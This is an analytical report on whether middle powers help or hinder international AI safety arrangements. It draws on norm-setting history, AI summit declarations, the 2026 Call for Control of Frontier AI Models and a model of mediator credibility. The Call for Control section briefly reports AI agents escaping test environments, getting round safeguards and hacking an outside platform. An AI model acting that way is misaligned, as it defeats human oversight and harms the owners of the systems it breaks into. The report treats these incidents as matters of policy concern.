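# Middle powers as brokers or spoilers in international AI safety arrangements

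## Middle powers and what an AI safety arrangement asks of them

A middle power is a state with real influence abroad but without the resources of a great power. Canada and Australia are the standard examples, and South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico have claimed the label more recently. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually covers any influential state other than the United States and China. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with those two in AI but still want a say in how others develop, use and govern it.

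The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI. At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind but make the best models that anyone can download and run. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability yet reached. The figures run to August 2026 and come from one database of notable models that doesn't cover every national project, but only a very large omission would change this finding.

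A safety arrangement is any international norm, agreement or institution, binding or not, meant to limit severe risks from advanced AI. The United States and China would have to accept the main terms of any arrangement that limited frontier models. Such an arrangement would probably also need things that neither country can supply alone, such as foreign chip-making equipment or inspectors whom both sides trust. Other governments could provide these, demand a lot in return, or refuse.

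### Three ways to define a middle power

Scholars have never agreed on which states are middle powers. Carr (2014), in *Is Australia a middle power?*, sorted their definitions into three approaches, based on a state's position, behaviour or identity.

Middle powers can be defined by position, behaviour or identity. A definition based on position covers the states ranked just below the great powers by economy, army or population. Canada and Australia generally come between 8th and 15th on such lists, well above the midpoint of the world's roughly 195 states. A definition based on behaviour covers states that build coalitions, negotiate and work through international organisations. One based on identity covers states whose governments call them middle powers and try to act accordingly.

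Definitions of a middle power based on resources, conduct and self-image can give different answers. Saudi Arabia ranks ninth in the world for military spending, which should qualify it on resources, yet *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) notes that scholars commonly leave it out. They also leave out Brazil and Iran, whose economies are larger than those of several accepted middle powers. The paper argues that even scholars who claimed to measure economic and military resources were tacitly selecting for Western liberal conduct. Australia's government rejected the label between 1996 and 2007, and its foreign minister, Alexander Downer, preferred "pivotal" power. Judged by self-image, Australia had stopped being a middle power, though its wealth and army had not shrunk.

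Carr describes a weakness in each approach in *Is Australia a middle power?*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' shorter version of the article. Rankings predict little about what states do. The behavioural definition is close to a tautology, since states chosen for being cooperative will be found to cooperate. And if a government can make its country a middle power just by saying so, the term means little. Carr instead proposed defining a middle power as a state that can defend itself and reshape particular parts of the international system to suit its interests, but cannot easily coerce others.

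Nine years later, Robertson and Carr had given up on the concept. They followed six self-described middle powers over two decades and found that the theory no longer helped distinguish these states from others or explain what they did. They argue that every version of the theory kept three assumptions from the 1940s: that middle powers look outward, work through multilateral bodies and behave as good citizens.

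The last of these would settle the question of brokers and spoilers before any case is examined, because if supporting agreements is part of what "middle power" means, no middle power can undermine one. A definition that leaves out conduct is safer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the frontier) but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. This definition covers Kenya and Nigeria, which few older lists would have included.

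### Niche diplomacy and small states

One useful idea from the behavioural school is that a country with limited money and few diplomats can still matter on a handful of issues if it puts its effort there. Gareth Evans, Downer's predecessor as Australian foreign minister, called this niche diplomacy, which he defined in *No Power?* (2012) as "concentrating resources in specific areas best able to generate returns worth having". Cooper (1997), in the edited volume *Niche Diplomacy*, linked the practice to the end of the Cold War, when the rigid hierarchy of two blocs loosened and left openings for states in between.

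Evans's favourite example is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. The United States wanted the treaty, but many governments would have seen a text pushed by Washington as a way to write an American advantage into law, so Australia took the lead. James Baker, then US secretary of state, told Evans that Washington had needed someone who "wouldn't frighten the horses". Evans is describing the work of his own ministry, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat. The case is also narrow, because Australia helped a great power get something it already wanted, which is much easier than persuading one to accept a limit it dislikes.

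Evans argues that niche diplomacy also serves a government's own interests. A government that helps with another country's problem today can expect help with its own tomorrow, and a reputation for principle can benefit its trade and wider politics. This self-interest makes niche diplomacy more dependable than it would be if it rested on goodwill, but a government may stop if it no longer benefits.

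Some small states have found another route to influence, though they have even fewer people, less wealth and weaker militaries than middle powers. In *Norm Entrepreneurs*, Ingebritsen (2002) studied Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland, which she describes as militarily weak and economically dependent. A norm entrepreneur promotes a new standard of conduct until others adopt it. Ingebritsen argues that the Nordic countries did this deliberately in environmental politics, conflict resolution and foreign aid by offering a model of how to behave, which she calls "social power".

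Evans counts the Scandinavian countries among the practitioners of middle-power diplomacy, while Ingebritsen calls them small, so the line between the two categories is loose. The distinction hardly matters for AI, because a small country that makes an irreplaceable machine, or that both Washington and Beijing trust, has more to offer in a negotiation than a large country with neither advantage.

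### Which countries host a frontier developer

"At or near the frontier" is too vague for sorting countries, so Schwab and colleagues borrowed a compute figure from California. Compute is the processing power that AI models need for training and use, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. One can measure the compute used to train a model by counting the arithmetic operations the chips performed.

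California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

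Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model at that scale by 30 July 2026. They rely on published outside estimates because many developers do not disclose enough to show whether their models reached that scale. Several places are hard to classify.

*France.* Mistral AI, in Paris, trains its own large models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the Californian threshold. Grok-3, from the American company xAI, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, some twenty times as many. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, and the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5. Mistral Large 2 would cross the Californian threshold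 only if its estimate were too low by a factor of almost 5, at the far edge of that range. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, but Schwab and colleagues still place Mistral below the threshold a year later. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", so on these estimates France has a developer above the EU's threshold but below California's.

*Canada.* Cohere, the other boundary case that Schwab and colleagues name, also trains and releases general-purpose models and also falls short. Epoch AI places 33 models above even the European line, and none of them is Cohere's.

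*The United Kingdom.* Google DeepMind has its head office in London and helps to train some of the world's most capable models, so a literal reading of the headquarters test would make the UK a host. Schwab and colleagues count it as a middle power, which makes sense only if the developer is Google as a whole. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) accounts for corporate groups by defining "affiliate" to cover companies under common control. For an international agreement, treating the UK as a middle power seems right. British ministers can regulate an office in London, but the American parent makes the final decision on what to train and where. The UK does have an unusual number of people who know how the work is done.

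South Korea's AI law applies its strictest duties only to models that meet three conditions, one of which is training with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to published estimates, no Korean company has reached that threshold, so for now those duties can apply only to foreign models.

The test is a poorer guide to leverage for the United Arab Emirates than for any other case, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters rather than where its chips run. If an American firm trained a frontier model in a data centre near Abu Dhabi, the Emirates would still count as hosting no frontier developer, even though their government could send in inspectors or cut the power.

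Schwab and colleagues map the European Union as a jurisdiction of its own, although it is not a state, because it makes binding AI law for its members. It makes sense to treat the EU as a single middle power when discussing access to its market, and to look at member states separately when discussing things they control themselves, such as diplomats or sites for talks.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* used a growth rate of about four times a year for the largest runs. At that rate, a developer at the level of Mistral Large 2 would cross 10²⁶ operations in little more than a year, but the leaders' training runs would have grown by the same factor. France would then host a frontier developer under the Californian definition without being any closer to the frontier. California's technology department must advise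 the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, so the threshold may change too.

### Norms, verification and compute controls

An AI safety arrangement can have three parts, and a country without a frontier developer has something different to offer in each.

Norms are shared standards for what governments and developers should and should not do. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an international initiative launched on 21 September 2026, aims to set some. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, according to TradeArabia's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A country without a frontier developer can contribute drafting skill and votes, and can make the text more legitimate by adding to the number of countries that support it. It can also refuse to sign, which would leave the text looking like the project of a small group.

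Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. A middle power can support it by providing inspectors, test laboratories and neutral sites, or obstruct it by keeping inspectors out of data centres on its own soil. Some of the capacity already exists, since eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings.

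Compute controls limit who may buy, own or use advanced chips, and how many. Negotiators find them attractive because chips are physical objects that few factories can make and that use a great deal of electricity, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. A country without a frontier developer can add export licences and customs checks, or let chips through to buyers the agreement is meant to exclude.

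Governments are already cooperating on something close to this. In November 2026, officials from the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is about protecting technology rather than making it safe, but an agreement that capped chips would need the same licensing offices and customs officers.

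Analysts disagree about how much middle powers' contributions matter. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals backed by about $10 million, lists the chip supply chain, data centres, independent evaluators, neutral verifiers and skilled people among those contributions. Anton Leicht, an adviser to the programme, is much more sceptical of middle powers' regulatory ambitions. Schwab and colleagues report his view that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over its own AI development as a strategic imperative, and that middle powers would do better to govern how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that these countries cannot by themselves write treaties that constrain the frontier laboratories, but can build the machinery around such treaties.

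Leicht's objection is hard to answer as long as Washington refuses any limit. It is much weaker if Washington and Beijing both want a limit but do not trust each other to keep it. The great powers themselves would then want outsiders involved, as they did over chemical weapons.

### Brokers and spoilers

A broker is a state that helps others reach or keep an agreement by carrying messages, drafting texts, hosting talks or checking compliance. It may have its own interests in the outcome, as Evans's account of Australian motives shows.

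"Spoiler" comes from the study of civil wars. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, used it for leaders and parties who believe an emerging peace threatens them and use violence to stop it, whether or not they have signed the agreement. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *The impact of spoilers on peace processes and peacebuilding*, widened the term to include governments and any tactic that hinders or delays a settlement. For AI diplomacy, the term has to be used in the wider sense and without the element of violence. A spoiler here is a state that weakens an agreement from inside or outside, whether it means to wreck the agreement or only to profit from others' restraint.

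Stedman's point that spoilers exist only once there is an agreement to undermine also applies to AI. While no agreement limits training runs, a country that builds data centres for any customer is just doing business. The same data centres would become a problem once other countries agreed to a cap. Even then, a holdout, meaning a state that declines to join, would do no harm by staying out if it had almost no chips and let none pass through its ports.

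A state can be a broker and a spoiler at the same time. A government might lend its laboratories to the inspectors and, in the same year, license a data centre for companies that want to avoid inspection in their own countries. Stedman observed that parties who sign a peace agreement for tactical reasons comply just enough to convince the others of their goodwill, and hosting the talks would be a good way to convince them.

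Whether a country looks like a broker or a spoiler also depends on who is judging. Singapore acted as a broker when it brought researchers from the United States and China together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It also signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside the United States. Officials in Washington will probably see no conflict between the two, but officials in Beijing may wonder how neutral Singapore can be as host of the next meeting.

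## Setting norms through declarations, summits and treaties

A country without a frontier AI developer can still try to change what other governments consider acceptable. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how this happens, a "norm life cycle" with three stages. First, a few people or governments argue for a new standard. After a tipping point, other states adopt it in quick succession, partly because so many already have. Finally, officials follow it out of habit and stop debating it.

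A weaker state can do the most early in the cycle. It starts by framing the issue, which means shaping what sort of problem people think it is. Generals had treated landmines as a question of military usefulness. Campaigners talked instead about farmers and children who lost their legs years after a war had ended, and the question was no longer one for generals to settle. Whoever then writes the text largely settles what everyone else will argue about, so drafting is a good use of a small diplomatic service. Governments that give up little by signing are usually the first to sign.

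Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members today. They drew the figure from very few cases, chiefly women's suffrage and landmines, so it is a rule of thumb at best. They added that the early adopters must include some "critical" states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Supporters also have to institutionalise the norm by writing it into treaties, agencies and procedures that will last after the ministers who backed it leave office. This often happens before the tipping point, though it need not.

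### Three weapons treaties

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly in October 1958, when only three countries had them. His first draft asked only for a committee to study the danger. Its key paragraph won 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained, and Aiken withdrew the draft. He raised the issue again every year. The United States voted for his text in 1959 while the Soviet bloc abstained, and in 1960 the Soviet bloc voted for it while the United States abstained. They disagreed over whether the United States could station nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Aiken's 1961 text avoided that dispute. Under it, nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons, and other states would not make or acquire any. The Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 December 1961.

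The two superpowers did most of the bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, but its first two articles follow the Irish scheme closely. France and China stayed out until 1992. The treaty has been joined by 191 states, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Ottawa treaty on landmines went much faster. Earlier UN talks had worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return in December 1997 and sign a total ban, which surprised most of the delegates. Austria wrote the draft. The final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and the delegates refused the exceptions that the United States wanted, including one for Korea. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122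 states signed, including France and Britain, which had both produced mines, but not the United States, Russia, China or India.

Parties to the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Between 2014 and 2020, even stated US policy followed the treaty's main terms everywhere except the Korean peninsula. But norms can also lose support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia.

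Austria, Mexico, Ireland, South Africa and others tried the Ottawa method again on nuclear weapons. They held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion does to people, then took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the treaty.

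The nuclear ban won as many votes in 2017 as the landmine treaty had signatures in 1997, but the results differed because of who had to change their behaviour. Dozens of armies had mines, so a ban among 122 countries eliminated a great many even without the United States. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, so a ban among the other countries eliminates none. The NPT dealt with the same weapons and succeeded because it mainly required the nuclear powers to help limit the number of their rivals, which they had come to want anyway. It also obliged them to negotiate disarmament, and they have done much worse on that.

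Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear cases. If twenty countries that train no frontier models renounced them, no training run would stop. On this record, a declaration by outsiders has a good chance of working only if it describes a restraint that Washington and Beijing may later want for their own reasons. But there are only three cases, and all of them concern weapons that governments own. Private companies build most frontier models, and they could lose customers and reputation abroad by ignoring such a declaration.

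### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 16 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, publicly argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). A researcher at Anthropic had publicly warned about the speed of AI development the week before. Støre's comparison with arms companies presents AI as a security issue, where people expect governments to act and question them if they don't.

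On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the two-page Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Støre gathered signatures partly by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that when he wrote to Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

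The full text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders start from recent incidents in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. AI, they write, "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
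2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

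This is softer than the title suggests. Agreeing to "explore" an institution doesn't commit anyone to creating it. The first demand is addressed to companies, but only governments can make tests mandatory, and the signatories don't promise to do so at home or say what the thresholds would be. Still, a later treaty could adopt the idea of a threshold that triggers a meeting of states and specify the figures. The language on access, an old demand of developing countries, probably made the text easier for African governments to sign.

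The Call had 22 signatories at its launch on 21 September, from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both Finland's president and prime minister signing. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Seven of the first 20 countries are in Africa, Asia or the Middle East, although Zeff et al. describe the movement as a club of Western leaders.

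The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Britain and France do not appear to be opposed. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to pursue his own text, the Manchester Compact, during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Several middle powers want to lead the drafting, which produces more texts but divides the signatures among them.

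### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea had started earlier, on a narrower subject. Their summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries endorsed a Call to Action. The United States and China both endorsed it, perhaps because it asked for so little. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), endorsement means agreeing that responsible use of AI should be higher on the political agenda. Great powers can also offer their own texts instead of following other countries' drafts. The American government used the summit to issue its own declaration on military AI and invited all states to join it, as Sterling reported for Reuters.

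At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the hosts proposed a more demanding text, the Blueprint for Action, which set out principles for how armed forces should develop and use AI. Sixty-one countries endorsed it, including the United States, but China sent a delegation and declined to endorse. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. In a short note, the Royal Australian Air Force presents the great powers' weaker engagement as a strategic choice for middle powers, which could write the "rules of the road" themselves.

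REAIM fits badly with the idea of a tipping point at a third of all states. Very nearly that many endorsed its first two texts, but support then fell by more than two fifths. The most likely explanation is that many endorsements had required nothing of the states and meant little, and that some US allies had signed because the United States did. The number of states endorsing an AI declaration may therefore overstate their commitment to it.

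Still, the two hosts had by then moved part of the work to a safer venue, the UN General Assembly, which adopted their resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. An expert commission that grew out of the first summit has published a long guidance report, *Responsible by Design*. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites that report and the two earlier REAIM documents as signs of shared international concern.

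### From Bletchley to Delhi

At the first summit on civilian AI, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Nobody has repeated that success. The declaration, which SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) put at about 1,300 words, contained no binding duties.

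South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work out when the risks from a frontier model become severe. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that the criteria they suggested included a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the ways people might misuse it. The summit's more lasting product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the Middle East. The companies undertook to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

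The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 shifted the focus from safety to investment and inclusion. China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. At the Delhi summit a year later, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

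| Text | Date | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Feb 2023 | about 60 countries | yes | yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Sept 2024 | 61 countries | yes | no |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | about 60 countries | no | yes |
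| REAIM text, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | 35 countries | no | no |
| Delhi declaration | Feb 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | yes | yes |
| Call for Control | 21 Sept 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | no | no |

The AI summits' declarations gained signatures as the summits focused less on safety. Since Bletchley, the United States and China have not both supported any text in the table that is mainly about severe risks. In *What AI Summits Are For*, written before the Delhi summit, Leicht called Bletchley a "slightly premature safety forum" and worried that its successors were trying to cover every question AI raises. He was probably right about the successors, but "premature" looks less fair after the incidents of 2026, by which time a forum that had kept to safety might have been useful.

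The UN has created a more durable body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Member states agreed to set it up in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over its design, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 expert members. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026 and lost by 117 votes to 2. No great power could veto the panel, because the Assembly decides by majority. But a panel created this way can only report; it cannot inspect a laboratory or demand documents.

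Its reports have still been useful to the governments that wanted a norm. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, recounts that the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" on 21 September, the day Støre and Stubb published their Call. The panel's main example was a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. The signatories' opening lines about AI systems that escape tests therefore agreed with the findings of a panel whose members 117 governments had approved.

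### Declarations without the leading states

Leicht expects both great powers to resist any limits that outsiders propose, and events in the week of the Call supported his view. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. At the Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China's ambassador took the opposite position, but China did not sign the Call either. The two powers also reached a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents.

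Critics in Norway were just as blunt. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, told Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, described the Call as a promise to want to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or sanctions behind it. Støre concedes that international control cannot work without the United States and China. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) makes the same point about Britain's plans. Aguirre welcomes the mood but has a different complaint. He wants governments to license AI companies at home and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, which any signatory can do without Washington's permission.

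One reply is that declarations supply the words for later agreements. The Irish resolutions are the best evidence. They bound nobody in 1961, but their central bargain was law by March 1970, when the NPT took effect. The Call for Control has had a small success of the same kind. France had not signed it, but on 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories name the Call for Control among the groundwork they build on. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, independent outside evaluation, and the publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format. The first two demands of September reappear there as commitments, but the third, for a new international institution,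 is much harder to find.

This is limited evidence. The two texts are only seven weeks apart and had many of the same supporters, so they may record the same opinion twice. The Paris Call, which contained firmer promises, also had fewer signatories. Only six countries had signed it at its launch: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Fifteen of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control were missing, although they could still join.

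The other reply is that declarations make refusal more politically damaging. The evidence that this works on governments is thin. The United States did move its landmine policy towards a treaty it had rejected, but this took more than 15 years and did not last. Before the nuclear ban treaty took effect, the United States privately urged countries that had joined to withdraw, which suggests that it found the treaty a nuisance, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. In September 2026 Trump rejected global AI rules in front of the General Assembly and suffered no visible consequences.

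Companies have responded more. Ten signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, although the government of their home country, the United States, did not. Signing committed them to little. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it has no real force. But companies' voluntary promises have become more binding before. In Seoul in 2024, 16 firms voluntarily promised to produce safety frameworks. By the summer of 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for much the same documents as a way to comply with EU law.

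Declarations made without the great powers have so far influenced companies more than governments. A middle power that drafts carefully now may see its wording adopted in a treaty, as Ireland did, but this could take a very long time. Meanwhile, it can get American companies to sign declarations that the US government won't, although Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call either.

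## Mediating between the United States and China

Twenty countries could launch the Call for Control without the United States and China, but mediation between the two requires both to take part. Britain has asked to mediate on AI, and Singapore has already done so in a modest way. How much either can help depends on what Washington and Beijing lack. A private place to meet, for example, does not help governments that already meet.

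### Venues, messages, drafts and inducements

A venue is the easiest thing for a mediator to provide. Switzerland did not need an AI policy to host the first formal talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024. Meeting there meant that neither delegation had to travel to the other's capital.

Carrying messages matters more when two governments can hardly talk. In 1971 Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, so Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, passed messages between them. Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing that July. The two governments then opened a direct channel through Paris and needed Pakistan much less.

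A mediator can also write a draft, which helps when each side would reject any wording from the other. In April 1962 eight non-aligned countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered the United States and the Soviet Union a memorandum on how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Both accepted it as a basis for talks, partly because its language on inspections was vague enough for each to read it differently. That vagueness did not settle the dispute, and the treaty that the two powers and Britain signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the hardest to detect.

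Some mediators pay for agreements or threaten to punish refusal. The United States backed the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel with billions of dollars in aid to both. No middle power could pay the United States or China enough to secure an agreement, although a few control supplies or markets that both want.

Bercovitch and Lee (2003), in *Mediating International Conflicts*, divide mediators' strategies into directive and non-directive ones. Offering inducements is directive because it puts pressure on the parties, while hosting talks and carrying messages leave them in charge. A middle power mediating between the United States and China will mostly have to use non-directive strategies, so its influence will depend on what it knows and whether the two sides believe it.

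### Why neutrality can make a mediator less credible

Sometimes a mediator gives its own judgement of what the other side will do. A warning such as "They will walk out if you insist on this" can save a negotiation if the listener believes it. The other side could say the same thing directly, but negotiators have every reason to claim that they are ready to walk out, so the claim alone proves little. They have the same reason to bluff to the mediator, so a mediator who only repeats what each side has said adds nothing on this point. It needs its own sources, such as intelligence, research or contacts in the other capital.

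A mediator also needs a reason to tell the truth. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a neutral mediator who wants only peace has no credibility on this question, although many diplomats assume that neutral mediators are the most trustworthy.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state is negotiating limits on AI training with a rival. It can make a large demand, such as inspectors in every big data centre, or a small one, such as an exchange of test results. The large demand is worth 80 to the state if the rival accepts it, but if the rival refuses, the talks collapse and the state gets 20. The rival always accepts the small demand, which is worth 50. If the state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of refusal, the large demand is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 on average. That is more than 50, so the state makes the large demand and accepts a 40 per cent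 risk of collapse. It would choose the small demand only if it thought the chance of refusal was above 50 per cent.

A mediator with good contacts in the rival's capital might have information that would change the state's estimate of the chance of refusal to either 10 or 85 per cent if the state knew it. If the state's original estimate of 40 per cent was sound, the information must be reassuring 60 per cent of the time and bad 40 per cent of the time, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 85 = 40.

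| What the state believes | Chance of refusal | Value of large demand | Value of small demand | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 40% | 56 | 50 | large |
| A reassuring report | 10% | 74 | 50 | large |
| A warning | 85% | 29 | 50 | small |

A mediator that cares only about avoiding a collapse wants the state to make the small demand, which never fails. If the state believed the mediator, a warning would always produce that result, so the mediator reports 85 per cent whatever it has learned. The state can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is accurate, relies on its own estimate of 40 per cent and makes the large demand.

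A mediator who shares the state's interests has no such temptation. It wants the state to try for the 74 when refusal is unlikely and to take the safe 50 instead of the 29 when refusal is likely, so it reports truthfully in both cases and the state acts on its reports. The talks now collapse only if the mediator reports that refusal is unlikely and the rival refuses anyway, which has a probability of 0.6 × 10 per cent, or 6 per cent. The state's average result rises from 56 to 64.4.

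The mediator need only partly share the state's interests. Suppose it loses 24 of its own points whenever talks collapse. When the news is reassuring, the state gains an extra 24 points if the mediator is honest, but honesty also adds a 10 per cent risk of collapse, an expected loss of 2.4 points for the mediator. It will be honest if it values each of the state's points at more than a tenth of one of its own. In his formal model, Kydd finds that the value an honest mediator places on the state's interests has a lower limit, always above zero, and an upper limit. A mediator far too keen on the state's victory would tell it to hold out even when the state itself, knowing the facts, would prefer to concede.

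Even an honest mediator with good sources may not change what the state does if the state has already made up its mind. If the mediator's information had moved the state's estimate of the chance of refusal only to 30 or 45 per cent, the state would have made the large demand either way. A mediator would probably have similarly little effect on a US administration convinced that China will sign anything, or that it will sign nothing.

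### What the Falklands and Kosovo suggest about AI

Kydd's two main cases come from wars. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell General Leopoldo Galtieri that Britain would fight and that the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milošević could believe them, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd notes that another scholar disputes this reading, arguing that Russia's interests had already diverged from Milošević's and that the invasion threat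 mattered little.

The wider evidence is suggestive at best. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan which found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones, but neutral outsiders may get the harder cases. He also cites Christopher Gelpi, who found that states did worse in crises when their own ally mediated, as one would expect if biased mediators succeed by getting concessions from their friends. But many of those mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have used rewards and threats on their allies.

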